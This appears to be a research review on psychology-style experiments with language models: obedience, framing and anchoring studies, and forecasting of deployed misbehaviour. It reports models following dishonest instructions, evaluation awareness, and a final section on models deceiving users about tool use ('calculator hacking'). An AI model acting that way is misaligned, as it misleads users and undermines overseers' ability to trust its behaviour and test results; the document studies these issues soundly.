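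The researchers also found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. This is a better comparison than any adaptation of Milgram's experiment for models, because people and models faced the same kind of request. It is also evidence against using Milgram's work as a guide to the danger. He asked why people who would rather not do harm give in to an insistent authority, whereas an engineer has to worry first about models that follow harmful instructions without any resistance.

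### What the ports leave out

Milgram suggested that obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". In models, both the tendency to obey and the tendency to refuse come largely from post-training, and the balance between them differs between developers and even between versions of one model. This may be why the results range from 0 to 28 runs out of 30 under identical conditions. Milgram could change how often ordinary people obeyed by changing the situation, but for models the choice of model seems to matter at least as much.

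Milgram's result also depended on deceiving his subjects into believing that a man was receiving real shocks. A model reads a description of a man, and has probably read many accounts of how the original experiment ended. If it recognises the experiment, it may obey every order because nobody will get hurt, or refuse because that is the answer people admire. Either way, the test would reveal little about how the model would respond to a real order to do harm. Researchers discuss this general problem as evaluation awareness.

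Milgram's experiment can still affect people when the victim is fictional. Mar Gonzalez Franco and Mel Slater repeated it with a computer-generated figure as the learner. In *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, they report that people who obeyed without enthusiasm still found the experience traumatic. Language models given the experiment also shock someone who does not exist, so subjects like these would be a fairer human comparison than Milgram's 40 men. Researchers who run the experiment on models nearly always compare their results with Milgram's 1963 obedience rate of 65% instead.

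Even that figure may not measure obedience in the ordinary sense. Kaposi and Sumeghy (2026) used Milgram's audio recordings to check whether his "obedient" subjects had followed the experimenter's instructions. According to Pihlakas and Dagohoy's summary, nearly half of the shock sequences from subjects who went to the end broke the rules of the memory test. Some subjects read out the next question while the learner was still protesting, which left him little chance of answering correctly, and then gave him another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected them, according to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026).

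Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the supposed scientific purpose had collapsed, and that the experimenter's silence allowed the violence to continue. Their reading contradicts the usual account, in which the men dutifully carried out orders for the sake of science. If psychologists are still unsure what the men were doing, finding that a model obeys at the same rate can't show that it is doing the same thing.

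Most of these rule violations could not occur in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's port, because the software reads the questions and the model only chooses whether to press. They can occur in Aher and colleagues' free-form stories. In one, Mr. Lopez gives repeated shocks from 315 volts onward, 15 seconds apart, to force the learner to answer. Nobody had told him to, and the simulated experimenter didn't correct him. One record is very little evidence, but if a port let the model run the whole memory test, researchers could count such departures and compare them with those on Milgram's tapes.

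## Framing: do equivalent descriptions change a model's choices?

A framing experiment changes only the description of a choice, without adding pressure from a group or an authority. An agent comparing suppliers should rate a supplier the same whether it is described as delivering 80% of orders on time or 20% of them late. People often fail to do this, so engineers have reason to check whether models fail too.

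Psychologists distinguish two kinds of framing. In *risky-choice framing*, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and the researcher describes the outcomes as gains or as losses, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In *attribute framing*, people judge one thing, and the researcher describes one of its properties positively or negatively, for example by stating the share of patients a drug helps or the share it doesn't. Both kinds require two descriptions that mean the same thing, but several studies of "framing" in models don't meet that requirement.

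### Two early results

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) tested GPT-3 on 704 versions of the disease problem. The versions differed in the number of people at risk (60 to 6,000), the gamble's chance of saving everyone (1/6 to 5/6), and the order and labels of the options. The sure option always saved a share of people equal to the gamble's chance of saving everyone, so both options saved the same number on average.

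| Gamble's chance of saving everyone | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| All versions | 45.4% | 74.1% |
| People in the original study (1/3) | 28% | 78% |

GPT-3's choices resembled people's when the gamble had a low chance of saving everyone. When the chance was above one half, it usually gambled under both descriptions. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, because a gamble that will probably save everyone feels less risky. But the usual theory of framing in people predicts otherwise. A researcher who tested only the original probability of 1/3 would have missed how GPT-3's choices changed at higher probabilities.

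*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested attribute framing on GPT-3.5. A doctor had tried a medicine on 100 patients, and the prompt mentioned either the 70 who improved or the 30 who did not. The model rated the medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 trials of the positive version and 4 in all 11 trials of the negative one. About 80 people gave average ratings of 5.2 for the positive version and 4.6 for the negative one.

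The averages are similar, but the human ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points (calculated from the published confidence intervals), while the model's ratings did not vary at all. Many people who read about the 30 failures must have given the same rating as people who read about the 70 successes. With GPT-3.5, everyone who mentioned the failures would have got the lower rating. The one-point gap is also a poor measure of how strongly the wording influenced the model. A slight change in probabilities could have made 4 the most likely answer instead of 5, and we can't tell from 11 identical answers whether the change was slight or large.

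### When the two descriptions differ in content

One of the largest framing effects reported in models comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, March 2026). Wang and Zhang ran two versions of a voting game on 82 models, 20 times per version, for 3,280 responses. In Scenario A, every living human must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. In Scenario B, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, but everyone survives if more than half choose B.

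The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second. The three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while the three DeepSeek models only went from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, and the outcomes match except in a tie, which Scenario B leaves open. But the prompts give different information. Scenario A states that choosing A guarantees survival, which readers of Scenario B have to work out. Scenario B doesn't specify who is voting, but it mentions that everyone could survive, which Scenario A does not.

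The best choice also depends on what other voters do. If they read the same prompt, describing A as safe will lead more of them to choose it, which makes a vote for B more dangerous and less likely to help save anyone. A model with fixed preferences could therefore reasonably choose A in the first version and B in the second. This doesn't happen in the disease problem because nobody else is choosing.

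The study is good evidence that these two prompts produce very different votes, but weak evidence of a framing effect like the human one. A fairer test would state the same facts in both versions, including that A is always safe and that everyone survives if at least half choose B, and vary only the wording.

*An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) has a similar problem. Payne gave five models scenarios with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same expected value. In a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 0.8% of the time when the score was tied and 85.6% of the time when their team was losing. But the losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, when a cautious play that prevents half a point is nearly useless. A coach who took more risks there would be responding to the score rather than to how the choice was described.

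### Advice that changes with the description

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) took much more care to keep the meaning constant. Their October study used 240 decisions about health, money, careers or legal claims, such as whether to adopt a treatment. Each decision appeared with four probabilities of success and three wordings, for 2,880 prompts. For example, the gain wording might give an 80% chance of success, and the loss wording a 20% chance of not succeeding. Two people checked that every pair described the same decision. This is attribute framing, because only the description of one action's prospects changes.

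Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 22.8%. Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no", so counting only those reversals would have made the models look almost perfectly stable.

Most of the changes went in the direction one would expect in people. Of the 2,153 changed answers, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these are 92% of the changes. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have changed their advice as often.

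Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. Rewriting the prompts in a conversational style made little difference.

Stating both probabilities in a common format cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities cut it only to 22.8%. The common format probably works by giving the model almost the same text whichever wording the user chose. It doesn't make the model less sensitive to framing, but an engineer can use it without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that advice can be consistent and still be bad.

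### Questions that suggest an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses "framing" in yet another sense. Its benchmark keeps the facts of a case fixed while the question hints at an answer. After reading about someone who wants to sue a shop that has closed, a model might have to answer "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a consumer question, correct?" Other versions add a premise that points towards the right or wrong answer.

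Nine open models averaged 52% to 61% on the yes-or-no questions, and none answered every question about even one case correctly. Each question had a plain and a negated form with opposite right answers, so a model that always said "yes" would score 50%, and the models' averages were not much better.

The consistency test was also strict, since a model had to answer all of about 63 yes-or-no questions per case correctly. A model that answered 95% of them correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get every question right in only about 4% of cases (0.95⁶³). The multiple-choice results are more informative. Models averaged 48% to 60% correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but answered every question correctly in only 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

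When the question named the right option, multiple-choice accuracy was 70% to 90%, compared with 55% to 62% for a neutral question. This is useful to know about models that take questions from the public, but it differs from the effect Tversky and Kahneman found, because a person who asks "Is this a courts question?" has revealed something about their beliefs, and a listener may reasonably take that into account. The models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better.

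### Why framing results conflict

A model that always picks the sure option can't show a framing effect, however much the wording influences it. Suppose that describing outcomes as deaths divides the odds of choosing the sure option by nine. A model that chose it 90% of the time would drop to 50%, but one that chose it 99.9% of the time would drop only to 99.1%. Bose's model almost always chose the sure option in blind prompts, so an influence of this size would barely have changed its choices there.

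Caution about gambles may be common among language models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), eight of nine models gambled on 10.8% to 38.1% of trials in which the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, and the ninth, GPT-4o-mini, gambled on 56.6%. To test whether wording affects a cautious model's choices, researchers could make the sure option worse until the model chooses each option about equally often, then change the description.

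Models that calculate present the opposite problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models nearly always picked the option with the better expected payoff and were largely insensitive to gains and losses. But in these gambles, one option usually had a better expected payoff. In the disease problem, the two options are equal on average, so calculation can't settle the choice, and even a slight influence from the wording could.

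Small differences in wording can also carry information. Payne cites the psychologist David Mandel, who found that people's framing effect in the disease problem largely disappears after accounting for how they interpret the numbers. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the sure option better than the researcher intended, or "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes it worse. Jones and Steinhardt wrote "exactly" in both versions, so this reading can't easily explain GPT-3's result.

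A scenario's topic can also affect a model's choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) started with two scenarios worded as gains and two as losses, on mostly different topics. Comparing them would have confused the effect of wording with that of topic, so the study also gave the models a version of each scenario with gains reworded as losses or losses as gains.

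### Does prospect theory explain anything in models?

The usual account of framing in people is *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel each additional gain or loss less strongly than the one before, and misjudge probabilities. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, write it as:

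value of gaining x = x^σ

value of losing x = −λx^σ

weight of probability p = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

A σ below 1 means that saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200. λ measures loss aversion and is above 1 if a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. γ describes how people distort probabilities. Wang and colleagues use human values of σ = 0.67, λ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685 for comparison.

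With these values, saving 200 people for certain is worth 0.48 times as much as saving all 600, while a one-third chance of saving everyone is worth 0.35 times as much, so the theory predicts the sure option. Losing 400 people for certain is 0.76 times as bad as losing all 600, while a two-thirds chance of losing everyone is 0.56 times as bad, so the theory predicts the gamble for this description.

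Loss aversion does not affect this prediction. Both options in the second version are losses, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. Much of the research on prospect theory in models tries to measure λ, but that measurement would do little to explain why a model shows this framing effect.

The estimates of λ, prospect theory's loss-aversion parameter, don't look human. Among Wang and colleagues' seven models, λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.0, and the theory fitted two of the models too poorly to be useful. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, prospect theory fitted eight of nine models better than the alternatives, but λ was only between 0.88 and 1.59. A flexible formula can fit the choices of a language model that generally prefers sure options, even if that model has nothing like human loss aversion.

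Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory with four adjustable parameters, but they fitted it to choices about only three pairs of gambles, each in a gain and a loss version. The fit was almost perfect for both GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-32B-Think, even though σ was 0.87 for one, which implies caution about gains, and 1.33 for the other, which implies a taste for risk. We can therefore learn little about either model from the good fit.

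Their measure of framing has another problem. The loss versions were real losses, such as a certain loss of $3,500 against an 80% chance of losing $5,000, rather than new descriptions of the same outcomes. They scored an agent as consistent if its choice flipped when gains became losses. An agent that always chose the better average outcome would flip, because a gamble with a higher average gain also has a higher average loss. A person who played safe with gains and gambled with losses, as prospect theory predicts, would also flip. Their finding that people were less sensitive to framing than conversational models therefore doesn't mean that people came close to ignoring it.

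Payne argues that models absorb prospect theory from human language, and reports that the framing effect vanished when he reduced the scenarios to plain mathematics. But the direction of the effect depended on the story. In a scenario about changing careers, the models chose the safest option 41.6% of the time when the prompt emphasised gains and 87.2% of the time when it emphasised losses, the reverse of the human pattern. Prospect theory's formula contains only amounts and probabilities, so it can't explain why similar numbers had opposite effects in the career scenario and the championship scenario. Human framing effects also vary between topics, so this is stronger evidence against the formula than against the idea that models resemble people.

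A better test would vary the probabilities and the stakes, and find the point at which a model switches from the sure option to the gamble. With the human values above, the theory predicts these switching points when 600 lives are at risk:

| Gamble's chance of saving everyone | Average number the gamble saves | Switching point, lives saved | Switching point, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 200 | 125 saved | 347 saved (253 deaths) |
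| 1/2 | 300 | 184 saved | 416 saved (184 deaths) |
| 4/5 | 480 | 327 saved | 521 saved (79 deaths) |

In the first row, a person reading about lives saved should take the sure option if it saves more than 125 people, while a person reading about deaths should take it only if it saves more than 347. GPT-3's choices conflict with the last row. At chances above one half, it usually gambled when the prompt mentioned lives saved, even though the sure option saved as many people as the gamble did on average.

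A model could have its own values of σ and γ, so researchers should estimate them from some of the problems and predict its choices on the rest. Prospect theory would have to predict those choices better than a simple alternative, such as expected value plus a fixed preference for sure options and a fixed shift when the prompt mentions deaths. This form of the theory also predicts that the switching points rise in proportion to the number of people at risk. If a model showed the framing effect with 600 people but not with 470 or 6,100, it would more likely be recalling the disease problem than choosing as the theory predicts.

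## Anchoring: are models biased by irrelevant numbers or short of better information?

Unlike a framing experiment, an anchoring experiment adds a number to the prompt, and the right response depends on where the number came from. An agent estimating the cost of a repair should take last year's bill into account but ignore a ticket number in the same prompt. Engineers should keep irrelevant numbers out of the prompt if they shift the agent's estimates, and provide better information if the agent relies on a number only because it has no better information.

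### Three explanations from research on people

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. A model that reasons in writing could do the same, and if it does, longer reasoning should take it further from the anchor. A model that answers immediately has no written steps in which to adjust.

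Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler (1997) proposed that asking whether a quantity is higher or lower than 65 brings to mind facts that fit a value near 65, which then influence the estimate. They called this selective accessibility. In support of this account, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring, as they should if people were simply adjusting too little from the anchor and could adjust further by trying harder. If something similar happens in a model, a question that compares the quantity with the anchor should affect its estimate more than a stray number does.

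People may also take the anchor as a hint, in which case anchoring need not be a mistake. Someone asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 km may assume the questioner picked a sensible figure. If models use anchors in the same way, their estimates should move toward a number from a reliable source but not toward one that is clearly random.

### How far a rational estimator should move

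Suppose an estimator treats the anchor as a noisy measurement of the true value, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 40. It also has a prior estimate, based on what it already knew, with a standard deviation of its own. The best combination of the two is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × prior estimate + w × anchor

w = (prior SD)² ÷ [(prior SD)² + (anchor SD)²]

If the prior has a standard deviation of 20, the anchor should get a weight of 400 ÷ (400 + 1,600) = 0.2. If the standard deviation is 200, the weight should be 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 1,600), or about 0.96.

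If both estimators have a prior estimate of 100, the better-informed one answers 90 after seeing an anchor of 50 and 110 after seeing an anchor of 150. The poorly informed one answers about 52 and 148. Their anchoring indexes are 0.2 and 0.96, equal to the weights they give the anchor. A high index is therefore not evidence of bias unless we know how uncertain the estimator was. A rational estimator with a prior standard deviation of 39 would have an index of about 0.49, which is the human average.

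An estimate is biased if it moves towards the anchor by more than this weight. An index of 0.5 is 0.3 too high for the first estimator but too low for the second. A number known to be random carries no information, so its weight should be 0 and any movement towards it is bias.

By this standard, the answers from Bose's model were not clearly irrational. Anchors did not affect its answers about facts it had learned, while its answers about invented quantities were close to the anchors. Bose notes that the model did not show the partial reliance on anchors that people show when they know a little, but he has not yet tested questions of intermediate difficulty.

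### Relevant comparisons and stray numbers

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models, including DeepSeek-R1, on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that they wrote with DeepSeek-R1's help. In 60 of the questions, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then estimates the quantity. One asks how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use in a year. The anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic metres, and the right answer is 6.9 billion. The other 40 questions follow an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

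The models answered each question 100 times per condition. Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if the two anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. For questions with irrelevant numbers, the answers had to change significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows eight of the models, with the reasoning models last.

| Model | Anchoring index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
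|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 to 0.6 | | |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Six of the 11 models had an index within or above the human range. The other five, including GPT-4o and both reasoning models, fell below it. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is widespread and that reasoning reduces it.

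We can't conclude from the comparison questions that the reasoning models are less biased, because those models may have better information. If every model treated the anchor as a measurement with a standard deviation of 40, the lowest and highest indexes, 0.278 and 0.618, would imply prior standard deviations of about 25 and 51. A twofold difference in the models' uncertainty before they saw the anchor would then explain the whole range. The anchors were also useful hints, because Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to have learned, and each anchor lay between half and twice the right answer.

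They also took the absolute value of each question's index before averaging, so answers that moved away from the anchor counted as anchoring. Even random differences between the two sets of answers raise this average, especially for models whose answers vary a lot.

Responses to the irrelevant numbers are better evidence of bias, because reading about a slot machine is no reason to change an estimate of a pelican's weight. The smallest models changed their answers on most questions, and Qwen3 changed its answers on 5%. But the measure again counts changes in either direction, so it shows that the irrelevant numbers affected the answers, not that the answers moved towards those numbers.

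If models anchored only because they lacked information, giving them relevant facts should reduce anchoring. Huang and colleagues added background knowledge to the prompts of two small models, such as the number of UK households for a question about plastic waste. The anchoring index fell slightly for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.463 to 0.418, and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.394 to 0.410. On questions with irrelevant numbers, Llama's anchoring rate rose from 29.0% to 62.2%, perhaps because the added facts often also contained numbers.

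Telling the models to think carefully didn't help either. The most effective remedy was to have the model set out its own criteria for an answer, as if it had seen no reference value, and then answer again. This halved the share of comparison questions on which Llama's answers were anchored, to 19.0%, but raised the share of irrelevant-number questions on which Qwen's were anchored from 35.0% to 50.0%.

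Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor. Bias is also hard to identify in a negotiation, because an opening offer is some evidence of what the other side will accept.

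### Shifts in the answer probabilities

Sampled answers can hide small effects, so Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured the models' answer probabilities directly. He gave six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, new versions of the wheel experiment, such as one about Asian countries in the United Nations. For each prompt, he calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighting each by its probability.

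Higher anchors usually raised this average. With the original anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift was 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Valencia-Clavijo treats the comparison only as historical context, because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from several. The direction of the effect mostly persisted with new anchor pairs, ranging from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, so the models' familiarity with the original pair cannot be the whole explanation.

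Most of these prompts attributed the number to a spinner, a wheel or a game, so a rational estimator would have ignored it. But the prompts then asked whether the true percentage was above or below that number, which a model could take as a hint. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of such a hint from bias caused by an irrelevant number.

He also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed to each prediction by removing parts of the prompt in every possible combination. In GPT-Neo-125M, higher anchors usually raised the estimate while the anchor's measured contribution fell. These results conflict less than they seem to, because he averaged the contribution over all 101 answers. An anchor can make high answers more likely and low ones less likely while its average contribution rises, falls or stays the same.

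### Confidence matters more than accuracy

In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman separated models' knowledge from their confidence. According to the summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. The researchers conclude that anchoring is a failure of robustness, not simply a lack of factual knowledge.

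The rational estimator behaves the same way. The weight it gives the anchor depends on the spread of its prior, not on whether the prior is correct, so if it is sure of a wrong answer, its estimate will barely move. We therefore can't use confidence to tell a bias from a sensible use of evidence.

The effect of a crude pull towards the anchor would also depend on the model's confidence. Suppose that reading a number triples the odds of giving it as the answer, whatever its source. An answer with a probability of 25% would rise to 50%, while one with a probability of 1% would rise only to about 3%. The less certain model would look more anchored, even though the number had multiplied the odds by the same amount in both models, without any weighing of evidence.

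### The same number from two sources

A better test keeps the number fixed and changes what the prompt says about its origin. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did this with 50 factual questions. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. One prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

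Qwen3 8B had an average index of about 0.95 for numbers labelled as random, so its answers almost repeated them. This is the clearest evidence of bias in any of these studies, because a random number should get no weight, however little the model knows. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed only small effects. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is weak evidence of resistance to bias, because screening had shown that it already knew too many of the answers for a formal test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was formally tested, and the effect of random anchors was not statistically significant.

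In Jhang's test, the index for gpt-oss-120B was 0.039, although the same model nearly repeated the anchors in Bose's invented questions. It therefore doesn't copy every number in its prompt. Jhang's questions had real answers, and the prompt called the number random. Either difference could explain why the number had so little effect.

Jhang also asked the models for five estimates with weights instead of a single answer, hoping to reduce bias. The index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3 but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B, so a remedy that works on one model may not help another.

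The design of a study can also determine its conclusion. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 reasonable versions of one anchoring test, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchors, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could choose versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Vaccaro presents this as a case for registering designs in advance, not as a measurement of anchoring. Some of the variation would also appear if models were estimating rationally, because they know more about some questions than others.

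### Tracing the anchor inside a model

All of these studies compare prompts with answers. *Activation patching* instead changes what happens in between, by replacing part of a model's internal activity in one run with activity from another run. If the answer changes, the replaced part must influence it.

Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B with ten questions on which models had shown anchoring. They first ran the complete prompt and stored the activity at every layer, or stage of processing. Then they ran it again with random noise added to important words, including the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activity for one word at one layer. The closer this brought the answer probabilities to those of the first run, the more that activity mattered.

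The anchor number and the words "higher" and "lower" all mattered, but only before the middle layers, and generally no more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues therefore call anchoring shallow. They see a partial parallel with selective accessibility because the words of the comparison seem to act early and automatically.

The evidence for this is weak. Adding noise to the anchor shows that the model uses the number, but not that the number moves the estimate closer to it. The point where the anchor stops mattering is also ambiguous, because models copy information between word positions. By the middle layers, the position of the final answer may already hold what the model took from the anchor.

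### The June 2026 circuit study

Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions from human research into multiple-choice questions, each with two possible anchors. The nine options included the right answer and both anchors. In one prompt, for example, a slot machine stopped on 15 or 49 before a question whose answer was 27 days. For a proper control, they replaced the anchor with a string of Xs of the same length. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after instruction tuning.

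They measured the competition between two options:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

The scores are logits, so a fall in m means the odds have shifted from the correct option towards the anchor. m fell in all four models, for both low and high anchors. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, a high anchor lowered m by 7.10 on average, which divides the odds by about 1,200 (e^7.10). In the version without instruction tuning, m fell by 2.29, which divides the odds by about 10. The fall was also larger in the instruction-tuned Llama than in the untuned version, although the tuned model's average answer moved less towards high anchors.

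Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. They looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries the effect of the anchor, in three steps:

1. They scored each edge by how much its activity differed between the control and anchored prompts, and how strongly m depended on that activity.
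2. They kept the highest-scoring edges as they were in the control run and replaced all other activity with activity from the anchored run.
3. They calculated how much of the difference in m these edges restored:

recovery = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) ÷ (m in the control run − m with nothing kept)

If m is 5 in the control run and 1 with nothing kept, a circuit that brings it back to 4.6 recovers 90% of the difference. Averaged across sizes, circuits found by the best edge-based method recovered 92% to 97%, compared with 60% to 71% for the matching node-based method. The effect therefore seems to depend more on routes through the network than on a few "biased" components. However, small circuits varied in how much they recovered. For low anchors, the top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the difference in the untuned Qwen but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama.

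The important edges were concentrated in Llama's earlier layers and in Qwen's middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues found shallow effects of anchoring in Llama, so their finding may not hold for language models in general.

Low and high anchors shared 66% to 71% of their top 5% of edges, and a circuit found with one worked almost as well for the other. An intervention that blocks low anchors may therefore block high ones too. Circuits transferred less reliably across instruction tuning. When Owusu and colleagues applied the tuned Qwen's highest-ranked edges to the untuned Qwen, recovery for low anchors fell from 92% to 29%. Developers who remove anchoring from a model would have to check for it again after further training.

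### What the circuits add

The circuit study identifies particular connections through which an anchor changes the model's answer, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. Restoring those connections restores the preference for the correct option. The study also shows that anchors that move answers in opposite directions act through largely the same connections.

But a model that uses evidence sensibly should shift its answer toward a number only if the number is informative about the answer. In this task, the number came from a slot machine that had no connection with the question, so the shift was a bias if the model understood that. The number also reappeared among the options, which may have made it look like a clue or made it easy to copy. The format clearly mattered. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen gave lower estimates after low anchors and higher estimates after high anchors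 on 66% of questions, but with two options it did so on only 2%.

Researchers could test whether the circuit responds to evidence by repeating the experiment with the number attributed to a reliable source. If the same edges carried the number with the same strength, its source would not be affecting how the model uses it. Researchers could also ask the model to repeat a number from the prompt and check whether copying uses the same edges that carry the anchor.

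### Graded questions and random anchors

The most informative behavioural test would combine questions of graded difficulty with numbers from different sources. Researchers would first ask each question many times without an anchor to estimate how uncertain the model is. They would then add the same number to every version, described either as a measurement with a standard deviation of 40 or as the output of a random-number generator. A rational estimator would have these indexes:

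| Standard deviation of prior knowledge | Anchor is a measurement | Anchor is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (knows the answer) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0 |

A model that matched both columns would be short of information rather than biased, and an engineer could help by supplying better facts. If it also showed the first column's values for random numbers, the effect of an anchor would depend on the model's uncertainty but not on where the anchor came from. An index of about 0.5 in every row and column would suggest that any number in the prompt pulls the model's estimates towards it to the same degree.

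Researchers need to estimate a model's uncertainty carefully, because it can give the same answer 100 times and still be wrong. They could also ask it for ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time, and check how often they do. The model might also treat a number in its prompt as a hint because the number may not really be random. It would have less reason to do so if it could run the random-number generator itself.

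Two further changes to the experiment would help separate the human explanations for anchoring. If selective recall causes it, a random number should have little effect once the researcher removes the higher-or-lower question. If insufficient adjustment causes it, the anchoring index should fall as the model reasons for longer, even when the reasoning adds no new facts.

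## Whether laboratory results predict what deployed agents do

Experiments that separate one cause of anchoring from another take time, and a team deciding whether to release a model may doubt that it needs them. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the loss is the same whether the agent deferred to authority or continued a pattern. On this view, a safety team should measure how often an agent misbehaves under realistic conditions and leave the study of causes to psychologists.

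### Forecasts that ignore the cause

The best evidence for the practical view comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

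Some rates of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in real use. Without relying on a theory of why models misbehave, the replayed conversations had predicted the direction of these changes 92% of the time in cases where they could be compared with a traditional test. The traditional test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, was right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

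The method works best when the near future resembles the recent past. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if models gained very different tools. The method can also miss rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

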